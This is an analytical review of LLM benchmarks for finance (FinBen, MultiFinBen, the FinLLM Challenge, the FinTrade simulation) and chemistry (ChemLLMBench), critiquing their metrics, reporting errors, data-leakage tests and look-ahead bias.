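On the summarisation task, all eight teams beat GPT-4's score of 0.20. The best, LBZ, scored 0.535, three others scored between 0.50 and 0.53, and the remaining four scored between 0.28 and 0.37. *'Finance Wizard' at the FinLLM Challenge Task* (2024) describes the third-placed team's method. The team trained Llama 3 on financial text, then on a mixture of financial tasks, and finally on summarisation itself. Each stage helped, but the last brought the large improvement. The leading scores are close to the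 0.514 that Mistral reached after fine-tuning, so the teams' models probably learned much the same thing, including how news agencies word their headlines. The Finance Wizard team warned that its final model might have lost some skill at the earlier tasks.

The classification results contain an error that hides how well the teams did. One team is listed with an accuracy of 0.49, an F1 of 0.01 and an MCC of 0.59, which is impossible, because a program that is wrong about half the time can't have so high an MCC. The F1 and MCC columns were probably swapped. Xie and colleagues compared the best team's listed F1 of 0.52 with GPT-4's 0.60 and concluded that the teams were slightly behind. But GPT-4's figure is a micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each item has exactly one label, and the best team's accuracy was 0.76. That team was therefore well ahead of GPT-4, after training on up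 to 7,750 labelled sentences that GPT-4 had not seen.

The organisers also wanted to know whether any team had trained on the test set. Their Data Leakage Test uses perplexity, which measures how surprised a model is by a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that has memorised the text has a perplexity close to 1. The test compares the model's perplexity on the training set with its perplexity on the test set:

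gap = |perplexity on test set − perplexity on training set|

A small gap between a model's perplexity on the training set and on the test set is a sign that the team cheated by training on both. A model trained only on the training set might have a perplexity of 5 on that set and 12 on the test set. If the team had trained it on both, the figures might be 5 and 5.5.

The test can also flag honest teams and miss cheating ones. A team that used no training data would have a small gap too, because both sets would be equally new to its model, and so would a team that trained too lightly for its model to memorise anything. A team that cheated could keep a large gap by training on the training set many times and on the test set once or twice. The organisers invited only the top three teams in each task to take the test, and they report neither the results nor how small a gap they would consider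 suspicious. Comparing each model's perplexity on the test set before and after the team trained it would be more informative, since training on the test set would lower that perplexity by more than honest training would.

### MultiFinBen's difficulty levels

Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Xie, built a successor called *MultiFinBen*. They object that FinBen has too many easy and similar tasks, and that models exceeded 60% accuracy without examples on seven of its textual analysis datasets. Their benchmark has 34 datasets in five languages and adds scanned documents, charts and audio. One new task gives the model a company's financial statements with news articles in all five languages. Three finance professionals spent 57 hours preparing the task's 152 questions.

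To choose among existing datasets, Peng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on each one and averaged the two scores. They labeled a dataset easy if the average was above 60, medium if it was 20 to 60, and hard if it was below 20. Within each combination of language, input type, task category and difficulty, they kept the dataset with the largest gap between the two models' scores, reasoning that a large gap reveals the limits of a model's ability.

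This method treats every low score as a sign of a hard task, but some low scores probably come from faulty scoring. ECTSum is in the hard group because all 22 models scored 0.00 on it, as did all the models in FinBen. FinQA is also rated hard because GPT-4o scored 5 and Llama 0, although Li and colleagues had found that the older GPT-4 answered 69% of the questions correctly. On TATQA, a similar set of questions about tables and text, GPT-4o scored 0 and Llama 44. The average of 22 makes it medium, and the gap of 44 made it more likely to be selected, since the rule favours large gaps. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o got all 1,668 of these questions wrong.

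The thresholds are also the same for every metric, although the metrics aren't comparable. Even the contest winner's ROUGE-1 score of 0.535 on EDTSum would fall short of 60, so a summary task scored this way is unlikely to count as easy. On fraud detection, nearly every text model scored about 50, which appears to be the benchmark's conversion of an MCC of 0. If so, the task would count as "medium" even though those models did no better than chance.

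Peng and colleagues report that average scores fell from 31.24% on easy tasks to 6.63% on hard ones. Some fall was certain because they used scores to define the difficulty levels. The averages also include zeros from models that cannot process the input. For example, 22 models averaged 7.50% on the easier set of multilingual questions, but eight of them accept only images or audio. The fourteen that can read text averaged about 11.8%.

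GPT-4o came first overall with 50.67%, the simple average of its scores on text, images and audio. A text-only model therefore gets zero on two of the three. Llama-3.1-70B beat GPT-4o on text, 42.21 to 40.91, but scored 14.07 overall. The text scores are more useful to a bank that wants to analyse written reports, though it would still have to set aside the datasets with doubtful zeros.

### Benchmarks of 2026

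Later projects have kept collecting datasets. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) describes a public leaderboard with 42 datasets in seven categories, and *Overview of FinMMEval 2026 Task 2* (2026) reports on a contest with short-answer finance questions in several languages. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o and should have little trouble producing a list of 150 digits. A high ECTSum score from one of them would partly reflect better instruction following, and a score of 0.00 would be a reason to check the script first.

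Other researchers have moved from single prompts to agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as search and spreadsheets. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, cites several others from the same year, including BigFinanceBench, which follows the workflow of financial research, and Hedge-Bench, which tests financial reasoning. Such tasks are closer to an analyst's work than labelling a sentence is, but their longer answers are harder to grade.

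## FinBen: credit, fraud, share prices and simulated trading

FinBen's other tasks use customer records and market prices. Their gold answers mostly record events, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, a card payment was fraudulent, a company went bankrupt or a share price rose. Annotators can't disagree about such answers, which is an advantage over labels on financial news. But the prompt may not contain enough information to predict them. If a careful borrower loses her job a month after taking out a loan and stops paying, the gold answer is "bad", although no lender could have predicted it.

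The Australian credit data is probably an exception. Its original title is *Australian Credit Approval*, which suggests that it records whether a lender accepted an application. If so, a model's answer is marked wrong whenever it differs from the lender's decision, even if the lender's decision was the worse one.

### Columns without meanings

Xie and colleagues made the prompts for the nine risk datasets from tables in which each row describes a customer, a transaction or a company. Some rows are readable. The sample prompt for one fraud dataset describes a woman in state number 25 with one card, a balance of 7,000, 16 transactions (none international) and a credit limit of 6. The correct answer is "good". A bank employee could make some sense of this, apart from the state number and the limit. FinBen doesn't test whether a model's answer changes when "female" becomes "male", which a bank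 would want to know.

Other rows are impossible for a reader to interpret. The prompt for the Australian data describes the column names and values as "meaningless symbols", which protect the customers' confidentiality. In the other fraud dataset, 28 of the 29 columns come from principal component analysis, which replaces the original columns with weighted mixtures of them. A column called V1 might be 0.6 times one unknown quantity minus 0.3 times another, and so on. The sign of each such column is arbitrary, because the method works equally well with all its values multiplied by −1.

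A model therefore can't use general knowledge of fraud to judge whether a high V1 is suspicious. A program can learn this from thousands of labelled transactions, but the language model is given one row and no labelled examples. All it can use is the payment amount, which is the only untransformed column, and perhaps the fact that fraud is rare. An experienced fraud investigator would do no better with the same information. A low score on this task is not evidence that a model lacks financial knowledge, and a high one could mean that its training data included published analyses of this public dataset.

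GPT-4 has an MCC of 0.47 on the Australian data, the highest that any language model reached on a FinBen risk task. This is odd because the data consists of meaningless symbols. GPT-4 may have treated larger numbers as signs of better customers, or the file may have been in its training data, since it has been public for decades. Reversing the coding of the columns would help to separate these explanations. A model that relied on the "larger is better" rule or had memorised which columns matter would then do worse than chance, while one that had only memorised exact rows would have an MCC of about zero.

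### Always answering "no"

Most of the events are rare, and this makes the scores hard to read. Suppose that 5 of 100 insurance customers make a claim, and a model answers "no" for all of them. Its accuracy is 0.95. Its F1 depends on how the two answers are combined:

F1 for "no" = 2 × 0.95 × 1 / (0.95 + 1) = 0.974

F1 for "yes" = 0

class-weighted F1 = 0.95 × 0.974 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.93

unweighted average F1 = (0.974 + 0) / 2 = 0.49

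The class-weighted version weights each answer by its frequency, so missing every claim barely lowered the model's score, but the MCC of 0 shows the failure.

Xie and colleagues don't say which F1 they used, but their results fit only class-weighted F1. On the Australian data, eight of the twelve models in the main results have an MCC of 0.00, and all eight have an F1 of either 0.41 or 0.26. If 56.7% of the customers belong to one class, always choosing that class gives a weighted F1 of 0.41, and always choosing the other gives 0.26. With plain accuracy, the two figures would add up to 1, and with an unweighted average F1 they would be about 0.36 and 0.30.

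The table gives the F1 and then the MCC for two language models. The last column has the best conventional models, which Feng and colleagues trained on labelled data in an earlier study. Xie and colleagues list these for only four of the datasets.

| Task | Gemini | InternLM-7B | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, transformed columns | 0.96 / −0.01 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
| Card fraud, readable columns | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.57 / −0.13 | 0.90 / 0.34 |
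| Bankruptcy, Polish companies | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.57 |
| Bankruptcy, Taiwanese companies | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.95 / −0.01 | not listed |
| Car insurance claims | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.00 | not listed |
| Travel insurance claims | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.12 | 0.91 / 0.15 |

On the first fraud task, InternLM-7B, a small general model, has a perfect F1 but an MCC of 0, almost certainly because it labelled every transaction honest. The conventional model has a lower F1 because it flagged some honest transactions as fraud, but it is the only one of the three that detected fraud at a rate better than chance. A bank that chose by F1 would therefore pick a model that detects no fraud.

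Gemini's 0.00 for travel insurance reflects the same failure to tell customers apart, but with "yes" as the answer for everyone. Claims are so rare in this dataset that a model that always answers "yes" has a weighted F1 of about 0, while FinGPT, which seems to have always answered "no", has 0.98.

Xie and colleagues attribute the single-answer pattern to weak instruction following and name two LLaMA2 models, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini shows the pattern too. If a model estimates that each customer has a 5% chance of making a claim, "no" is the best answer for every one of them. An insurer should charge a customer with a 15% chance of a claim more than one with a 3% chance, but the correct yes-or-no answer is "no" for both. The model could instead give a probability for each customer. Its score could then be the share of pairs, each with one customer who claimed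 and one who didn't, in which it gave the higher probability to the one who claimed. A model that guesses would score 0.5, however rare the claims are.

The scores also do not reflect the cost of an error. FinBen counts a missed fraud of $5 the same as one of $5,000, although the prompt for the transformed fraud data includes a note that payment amounts can be used to weight errors by cost.

### The same scores on eight datasets

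GPT-4's results on the risk tasks are mostly unusable. In the June 2024 version of the paper, Xie and colleagues report the same F1 (0.55) and the same MCC (−0.02) for GPT-4 on eight of the nine datasets. Across those eight, ChatGPT's scores are also identical (0.20 and −0.10), as are LLaMA2-70B's (0.17 and 0.00). The NeurIPS version, published at the end of 2024, adds six Spanish datasets and repeats all of these figures.

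The eight datasets cover loans, card fraud, bankruptcy and insurance claims, and the share of bad cases varies from about a third to well under one percent, so no model would get identical scores on all of them. Most likely, someone copied the results for the German credit data, the first in the list, into the other seven rows. LLaMA2-70B's score of 0.17 supports this, because a model gets that score on the German data by calling every customer a bad risk, whereas a constant answer on the Taiwanese bankruptcy data gives either 0.95 or about 0.

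So FinBen has usable GPT-4 results for the Australian data and perhaps the German data. Its figures can't be used to compare GPT-4 with Gemini on fraud detection or the other tasks in those seven rows. The other models' results, which vary between datasets as one would expect, still support the general finding that language models did poorly on these tables.

### Will the share price rise?

The forecasting task uses BigData22, ACL18 and CIKM18, three older datasets of tweets and past share prices. The prompt names a share and a date and asks whether the closing price will rise or fall. According to *PIXIU*, which used the same datasets, a rise is a gain of more than 0.55% and a fall is a loss of more than 0.5%. Days with smaller changes have no label, so the test seems to leave them out. A trader can't do that, because nobody knows in advance which days will have small changes.

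The table shows accuracy, then MCC. Logistic regression and XGBoost are standard statistical programs, and SLOT is a neural network designed to predict share prices from tweets.

| Method | BigData22 | ACL18 | CIKM18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.54 / 0.03 | 0.52 / 0.02 | 0.57 / 0.02 |
| Gemini | 0.55 / 0.04 | 0.52 / 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.52 / 0.04 | 0.53 / −0.04 |
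| XGBoost | 0.52 / −0.04 | 0.49 / −0.02 | 0.58 / 0.07 |
| SLOT | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.59 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.09 |
| The more common answer every time (estimate) | 0.55 / 0 | 0.51 / 0 | 0.58 / 0 |

The last row comes from models that seem to have given one answer throughout. On BigData22, for example, FinGPT and Falcon-7B both have an MCC of 0.00, and their accuracies of 0.45 and 0.55 add up to 1, as they would if one model always predicted a rise and the other always a fall. GPT-4 scored 57% on CIKM18, where always giving the more common answer would have scored about 58%.

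Multiplying an MCC this small by the square root of the number of items gives a quick test of whether it could be due to chance. A model that guesses is unlikely to get a result beyond about ±2. GPT-4's results come to 1.2, 1.2 and 0.7. Gemini reaches 2.4 on ACL18, which has 3,720 items, but FinBen has 66 such scores from 22 models, and about three would pass the test by luck even if every model were guessing. SLOT's MCC of 0.21 on ACL18 comes to 12.8, which luck doesn't explain.

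Xie and colleagues conclude that all language models "lag behind traditional methodologies" in forecasting. The models did lag behind SLOT and one or two other specialised networks, but two standard methods, logistic regression and a random forest, did no better than GPT-4. A fairer summary is that almost nothing worked, and a few networks trained for the task worked slightly.

Low accuracy here is weak evidence that a model lacks financial skill. The tweets and prices were public, and other traders had already acted on them, so there may be little left to predict. No human analysts took the test, and they might have scored 52% too. Even a small advantage can make money. If a typical move is 1.5%, a trader who is right 52% of the time gains an average of 0.04 × 1.5%, or 0.06%, per trade before costs. The trades are profitable only if they cost less than that, and FinBen's score doesn't include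 trading costs.

### How the trading simulation works

FinTrade, the dataset for the trading task, covers ten shares: Tesla, Netflix, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Disney, General Motors, the Chinese carmaker NIO and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It has daily prices for 497 trading days, between 957 and 3,233 news items per share, and summaries of quarterly and annual reports for every company except NIO and Coinbase.

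The language model works inside FinMem, an agent program that keeps information in short-term, medium-term and long-term memory, with a further store for reflections. The model receives its current holding, the recent movement of the share price and information from these stores. It answers buy, sell or hold, gives a reason, and names the memories it relied on. The prompt also includes instructions to consider the price's momentum, to seek risk when the model's cumulative return is zero or positive, and to avoid risk when the return is negative.

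Xie and colleagues report only models with at least 70 billion parameters, because smaller ones couldn't follow the instructions and ended up simply holding. They use several measures, of which three matter most. Cumulative return is the sum of the daily returns. The Sharpe ratio compares the return with how much it fluctuates:

Sharpe ratio = (average daily return / standard deviation of daily returns) × √252

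The factor √252 converts a daily figure to an annual one, since a year has about 252 trading days. The formula usually subtracts the interest on a safe investment first, but FinBen's figures match the version that skips this step. On Tesla, GPT-4 earned 68.31% in 126 days, or 0.542% a day, with a standard deviation of 2.978%. Dividing the daily return by the standard deviation gives 0.182, and multiplying that by √252 gives 2.89.

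Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall in a portfolio's value from an earlier peak. If a portfolio goes from 100 to 120, then to 90, and ends at 130, the drawdown is 30/120, or 25%, although the investor made money overall. GPT-4's drawdown on Tesla was 10.8%, compared with 57.7% for buying the share and holding it.

### The results

| Strategy | Published average return over ten shares (%) | Average calculated from the ten per-share results (%) | Published average Sharpe ratio |
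|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | −4.00 ± 22.39 | −3.84 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 28.19 ± 25.27 | 26.80 | 1.51 |
| Gemini | 14.95 ± 28.04 | 21.87 | 1.03 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.48 ± 22.23 | 4.66 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 4.02 ± 24.65 | 3.72 | 0.52 |
| LLaMA3-70B | −2.57 ± 22.63 | 3.07 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | −5.54 ± 19.12 | −6.94 | −0.19 |

The published averages don't match the per-share results in the same paper. Recalculating the averages from those results makes little difference for most strategies, but it cuts Gemini's gap to GPT-4 from 13 points to 5 and turns LLaMA3-70B's loss into a gain.

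The strongest evidence in GPT-4's favour is that it did better than buy and hold on all ten shares. However, 78% of its total advantage came from Tesla, Amazon, NIO and Coinbase, which each lost more than 15% over the test. Buy and hold was easy to beat on those four shares, since keeping the money in cash would have done so. A program that never traded would have returned 0, which is better than the average return of buy and hold and better than GPT-4o's return.

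GPT-4o lost more than buy and hold in Xie and colleagues' table, although they say in their conference slides that all the language models outperformed that strategy.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's result on Tesla shows how a model can do well without making any trading decisions. It returned 25.2137%, while buy and hold returned −25.2137%, with the same daily volatility to four decimal places. GPT-3.5 must have bet against Tesla every day, probably by taking a short position and never changing it. Taking a short position means borrowing shares and selling them, which makes money if the price falls. The exact match also implies that the simulation charged nothing for trading or for borrowing shares.

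Sharpe ratios can mislead as well. LLaMA2-70B had the best one on Amazon, 1.97 against GPT-4's 0.49, with a drawdown of zero. But its daily volatility was only about a fifth of Amazon's. If Amazon's price was about as volatile as usual on the days the model held a position, there were only about five such days out of 126 trading days, and its high ratio came from luck on those few days.

### How much can six months show?

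FinBen gives no dates for its trading test, but its results match the period from 6 October 2022 to 6 April 2023. In the per-share results, the Sharpe ratio is always twice the cumulative return divided by the annualised volatility, as it would be for a test of 126 trading days, or half a year. Tesla closed at $238.13 on the first date and $185.06 on the second. The natural logarithm of 185.06/238.13 is −0.2521, which is FinBen's buy-and-hold return for Tesla. The returns for Netflix and Alphabet also match these dates. FinBen's returns are therefore logarithmic, and an investor who held Tesla lost 22% rather than the 25% that the reported return suggests.

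Six months is a short time for measuring trading skill. The uncertainty in an annual Sharpe ratio, as one standard error, is roughly the square root of 252 divided by the number of days:

√(252 / 126) = 1.41

On a single share, a strategy with no skill could easily have a Sharpe ratio between −2.8 and 2.8. GPT-4's 2.89 on Tesla is just outside this range. Averaging over ten shares narrows the uncertainty, but by less than ten independent tests would, because seven or eight of the shares are in technology or consumer companies, whose prices tend to move together. GPT-4 was also the best of six models, and the highest of six scores would look good even if all the models were guessing.

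The results are moderate evidence that GPT-4 traded well in FinMem during that half-year, but weak evidence that it would do so in another. The prompt told the models to consider momentum, and a simple program that bought rising shares and sold falling ones might also have profited from the large moves in Tesla, Netflix and NIO. Xie and colleagues did not compare the models with such a program. They compared them with buy and hold and with three programs that learn to trade by trial and error, all of which lost money.

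GPT-4o's loss is another reason for doubt. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 and scored about as well or better on most general tests, yet its average return was more than 30 points lower. GPT-4 is unlikely to have had a trading skill that its successor lost. Chance, or a prompt that happened to suit one model, seems a better explanation.

In the FinLLM Challenge, a 2024 contest that used FinBen's tasks, four teams traded four securities, and the winner, Wealth Guide, had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.93. Xie and colleagues write that Wealth Guide fell short of GPT-4 but outperformed other large models. That comparison isn't valid, because only Microsoft was in both tests, and Gemini's ratio in FinBen was higher, at 1.03. The published scores for the other three teams also contain errors. Each team's average matches its ratios for the four securities only if one to three of those ratios have the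 wrong sign. The second-placed team's ratios, as printed, average −0.36, but its published average is 0.48.

### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias arises when a test on past data gives a trader information that only became available later. With a language model, that information can come from its training data. A model trained on articles from 2023 about Tesla's fall in late 2022 could sell at the start of the test and still cite only the news in the prompt as its reason.

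OpenAI gives September 2021 as the end of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, and Meta gives September 2022 for most of LLaMA2's, both before the test began. The training data for GPT-4o runs to October 2023 and that for LLaMA3-70B to December 2023, so both models could have learned what happened in the test period. But these two had the lowest published returns, which suggests that any exposure to the period in training didn't help much.

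It is unclear whether look-ahead bias could explain GPT-4's lead, because Xie and colleagues don't say which version they used. The original version's training data mostly ended in September 2021, too early for the bias to explain the lead. Later versions under the same name include data up to 2023, so the bias might explain it if they used one of those.

The share-price task is similar. The ACL18 and CIKM18 datasets date from 2018, so their prices predate every model in FinBen, and the prompts name both the share and the date. The models still did no better than chance, so they evidently didn't remember daily price moves. A famous share's terrible half-year is much easier to remember, so the trading task is more vulnerable to memorisation than the forecasting task.

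Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing company names and dates with neutral labels, though a model may still recognise Tesla from news about electric cars and its chief executive. They can also test only on dates after the model's training data ends, which leaves a short test period for a new model. Or they can run the test live, so that the model makes each decision before the price is known. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which FinBen co-author Alejandro Lopez-Lira also co-wrote, is a live benchmark for trading agents in several markets (listed in *Publikationen von Lopez-Lira, A*, UK National Centre for Text Mining).

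A live test removes look-ahead bias but not the problem of sample size. By the same formula, estimating an annual Sharpe ratio to within about 0.5 would take around 16 years of trading one share. A test over many unrelated shares would take less time, but the model would probably be obsolete by the end. Repeating FinTrade with 2026 models would take only days, but the results would be weak evidence of how well they trade, since their training data covers the whole test period and probably includes FinBen.

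## ChemLLMBench: predictions checked against chemical databases

Like FinBen's risk tasks, ChemLLMBench takes its gold answers from records. Chemical databases list a molecule's name, whether it blocked a virus in a laboratory screen, or which product a reaction gave. Olaf Wiest, a chemistry professor at the University of Notre Dame and one of the benchmark's makers, guided the choice of tasks in discussions with senior PhD students at a research centre for computer-assisted synthesis. They chose eight tasks from practical chemistry, which Guo and colleagues sorted into understanding, reasoning and explaining.

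### Molecules as lines of text

Nearly every task uses SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text:

| Molecule | SMILES | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | CCO | Neighbouring letters are bonded atoms |
| Acetic acid | CC(=O)O | Parentheses hold a side branch, and "=" is a double bond |
| Cyclohexane | C1CCCCC1 | Two atoms with the same digit are bonded, which closes a ring |
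| Benzene | c1ccccc1 | Lower-case letters are atoms in an aromatic ring |

SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms because a reader can work them out from the number of bonds each atom forms, which is four for carbon and two for oxygen. In CCO, the first carbon has one neighbour and therefore three hydrogens, the second has two neighbours and two hydrogens, and the oxygen has one neighbour and one hydrogen. This gives C2H6O, the formula of ethanol. COC has the same formula but is dimethyl ether, a gas.

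In a written reaction, a dot separates molecules and ">>" comes before the product. For example, CC(=O)O.CCO>>CCOC(C)=O means that acetic acid and ethanol react to form ethyl acetate.

A molecule can have several correct SMILES strings. Ethanol, for example, can be written as CCO or, starting from the other end, as OCC. A fair scoring script has to convert the model's answer and the gold answer to one standard spelling before comparing them, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *Chem-R* when they tested a chemistry model on these tasks. Comparing the raw text can be badly misleading, because CCO is only one edit away from CO, which is methanol and poisonous, but two edits away from OCC, which is still ethanol.

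Guo and colleagues blame much of the models' poor performance on SMILES notation. Language models split text into tokens, and they can split a SMILES string at points that have no chemical meaning. The researchers also tried SELFIES, a notation in which any sequence of symbols is a valid molecule. When GPT-4 predicted reaction products, switching to SELFIES cut the share of impossible molecules from 7% to 1%, but accuracy also fell, from 23% to 11%. They suspect this is because SELFIES is much rarer than SMILES in the models' training data.

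### Eight tasks and their databases

| Task | Input | Gold answer | Source | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | A molecule's SMILES or systematic name | The same molecule's name, SMILES or formula | PubChem, a public database of molecules | Exact match |
| Properties | SMILES | Yes or no, for example whether the molecule inhibits HIV | Five datasets from MoleculeNet, a collection for testing prediction programs | Accuracy, F1 |
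| Yield | A reaction | High or not | Two sets of automated experiments | Accuracy |
| Reaction product | Starting materials and reagents | The product | US patents (USPTO) | Exact match |
| Reagent selection | A reaction and a list of options | The option with the best yield | Automated experiments | Accuracy |
| Retrosynthesis | A product | The starting materials | US patents (USPTO) | Exact match |
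| Molecule design | A description in words | SMILES | ChEBI, a database of molecules relevant to biology | Exact match, text overlap, structural similarity |
| Captioning | SMILES | A description in words | ChEBI | Text overlap |

Of these sources, the automated experiments give the best gold answers. Researchers ran thousands of small reactions under standardised conditions and measured every yield, so the data include failures as well as successes. The patent data, which software extracted from the text, mostly cover reactions that worked.

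### Similar molecules in the prompt

Guo and colleagues told the models to act as an expert chemist and return only the answer. Their longer prompts also explained the notation, restricted the output and gave worked examples, chosen at random or by similarity to the question.

To measure similarity between molecules, they used fingerprints, lists of the small fragments that each molecule contains. If one molecule has a kinds of fragment, another has b, and they share c, their Tanimoto similarity is

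T = c / (a + b − c)

If one molecule has 20 kinds of fragment, another has 25, and they share 15, there are 30 different kinds in total, so their Tanimoto similarity (T) is 15/30, or 0.5. For questions answered in words, ChemLLMBench compared the text instead.

The choice of examples mattered enormously. The last column gives programs that researchers trained on large labelled datasets for the task:

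| Task | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, random examples | GPT-4, similar examples | Trained program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction product (exact match) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 23.0% | 93.8% (Chemformer) |
| Retrosynthesis (exact match) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 11.4% | 53.6% (Chemformer) |
| Molecule design (exact match) | 4.6% | 6.0% | 17.4% | 29.0% (MolT5-Large) |
| Captioning (BLEU-4, a text-overlap score) | 0.013 | 0.140 | 0.365 | 0.383 (MolT5-Large) |
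| Inhibiting BACE, an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease (accuracy) | 49.9% | 58.8% | 67.9% | 81.0% (XGBoost) |

Guo and colleagues point out that the language models saw only a few examples in each prompt, while the trained programs learned from the whole dataset. But the search for similar reactions drew on 409,035 labelled reactions, so GPT-4 had the help of a large database, just as Chemformer did. For a reaction with no close precedent, a chemist should expect GPT-4's accuracy to be nearer 1.2% than 23%, although Chemformer would probably do worse on such a reaction too.

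ChemLLMBench lacks a useful baseline, a program that copies the answer of the most similar training item. This program would rarely give the exact product of a new reaction, but it might do well on captioning because ChEBI's descriptions follow set phrases. Without this baseline, readers can't tell how much GPT-4 added to the retrieved captions.

Guo and colleagues compared prompt settings on 30 validation items per dataset, then ran five of them on the 100 test items. Thirty items are too few to distinguish settings that perform similarly, since the margin of error at 20% accuracy is about 14 percentage points. The highlighted result is usually the best test score among these settings, so it is biased slightly upward.

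GPT-4's accuracy on reaction products varied by only about two points across five runs, but the margin of error from testing only 100 items is about eight points. That is too small to matter for the comparison with trained programs, since GPT-4 and Chemformer are 71 points apart, but it can affect the ranking of language models. On retrosynthesis, an older OpenAI model called Davinci-003 ranked first with 12.2% and GPT-4 second with 11.4%, a difference of less than one question in 100.

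### Names and formulas

Systematic names follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). In one test item, the name is ethyl 2-acetyl-3-aminobut-2-enoate and the reference SMILES is CCOC(=O)C(C(C)=O)=C(C)N. GPT-4 answered CCOC(=O)C=C(C)C(=N)C. The answer correctly begins with the ester group CCOC(=O), which "ethyl" and "oate" together indicate. But it omits the acetyl group, C(C)=O, so it has two oxygen atoms instead of three.

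GPT-4 got none of the 100 SMILES-to-name questions right and at most 1.4% of the name-to-SMILES questions. STOUT, a program trained for this translation, scored 55% and 70%. Guo and colleagues give 8% as the best accuracy on the naming tasks in their summary, but in their detailed results GPT-4 scored 11.8% on converting names to formulas.

A formula is easier to produce than a name, but the model still has to count every atom and infer the hydrogens. *Back to Basics* (2026), which trains models to read molecular structure, therefore uses formulas as an overall check that a model understands a molecule's atoms and bonds. In one ChemLLMBench item, GPT-4 counted nine carbons in a molecule that has eight. Training can largely fix such errors; *SciReasoner* (2025) reports accuracy above 93% on formulas for a small model with scientific training.

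General models have improved greatly at names too. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 9,201 molecules that entered PubChem after the model's release. GPT-5 could not have learned the answers there, although some of the molecules may have appeared elsewhere earlier. With little time to reason and no tools, it converted 43.7% of names to SMILES and 43.5% of SMILES to names. The scoring was also fairer than in 2023. A program called OPSIN turned each name back into a structure, so any correct name earned credit, even if it differed from PubChem's.

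The results depend heavily on the molecules. Runcie and colleagues left out salts and molecules with stereochemistry (the arrangement of atoms in space), which makes names longer and easier to get wrong. In *SpecMol* (2025), GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash named at most 6% of molecules correctly. STOUT scored 30% on the same test, compared with 55% on ChemLLMBench, so the *SpecMol* test was probably harder or its scoring stricter.

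Chemists rarely need a language model to do this conversion alone. OPSIN turns names into structures, and RDKit, a free chemistry program, can read SMILES and count atoms reliably. The low scores are a good reason to connect a model to such programs, but they are weaker evidence of how a model that already uses these programs would perform.

### One recorded route

In retrosynthesis, the model works backwards from a product to the materials that could make it, and there is usually more than one answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the gold answer joins two fragments by a Suzuki reaction, which forms a bond between two carbon atoms. One fragment carries bromine and the other a boron group. A chemist might use iodine instead of bromine, or put the boron group on the other fragment. Either could work, but the script would mark both wrong.

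In ChemLLMBench's reagent selection task, the model must choose which of several starting materials gives the best yield. Materials that carry the same fragment can appear as alternatives, as in one question that offers two different boron compounds.

Exact match therefore underestimates how many of a model's routes would work. The size of the underestimate is unknown, but chemists could estimate it by judging a sample of the "wrong" answers. Chemformer, which scored 53.6% under the same rule, was trained on recorded routes and may have learned which of several workable routes patent chemists tend to choose. That could explain some of its lead over GPT-4.

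*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) presents ether0, a chemistry reasoning model whose training assessed proposed routes with a machine-learning model and a lookup filter instead of comparing them with one recorded route. When Wang and colleagues tested ether0 by exact match, it predicted 65% of reaction products correctly but only 4% of the recorded starting materials. It may have proposed other routes that would work, since its training did not reward it for matching the patent.

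A single gold answer is fairer for predicting reaction products than for retrosynthesis, because the starting materials and conditions usually determine the main product. GPT-4's 23% on product prediction is therefore better evidence of weak chemistry than its 11% on retrosynthesis. When it was prompted without examples, 17.4% of its predicted products were invalid SMILES strings, which don't describe possible molecules.

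### High yield or not

A reaction's yield is the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. The model has to decide whether a reaction is high-yielding, which Wang and colleagues define as above 70%. The reactions come from two families that chemists use to make drugs, Buchwald-Hartwig and Suzuki. Guo and colleagues called GPT-4 competitive on this task. Given eight examples, it scored 80.0% on Buchwald-Hartwig reactions and 76.4% on Suzuki reactions. UAGNN, a trained network that represents molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds, scored 96.5% and 95.7%.

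GPT-4 probably did no better than a model that always answers "no". Without examples, it scored 32.2% and 21.4%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. This would happen if it called most reactions high-yielding when few were. The later GPT-4o scored exactly 20% on both sets in Wang and colleagues' tests. If a fifth of the reactions had high yields, a model that always answered "yes" would get that score, and one that always answered "no" would get 80%.

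Guo and colleagues don't report the share of high-yielding reactions, and unreadable replies could also explain part of the low scores. They report only accuracy for this task, though F1 or MCC would have helped settle the question. If the 80% baseline is right, the examples mainly taught GPT-4 that high yields are rare.

UAGNN's 96% is also limited evidence of how well it would handle new chemistry. Each dataset combines a limited set of ingredients in thousands of ways, so a randomly chosen test reaction mostly contains ingredients that were in the training data. Predicting yields for a new starting material would be harder. Guo and colleagues found that GPT models did as badly as the trained programs on yields from patents, where the reactions are much more varied.

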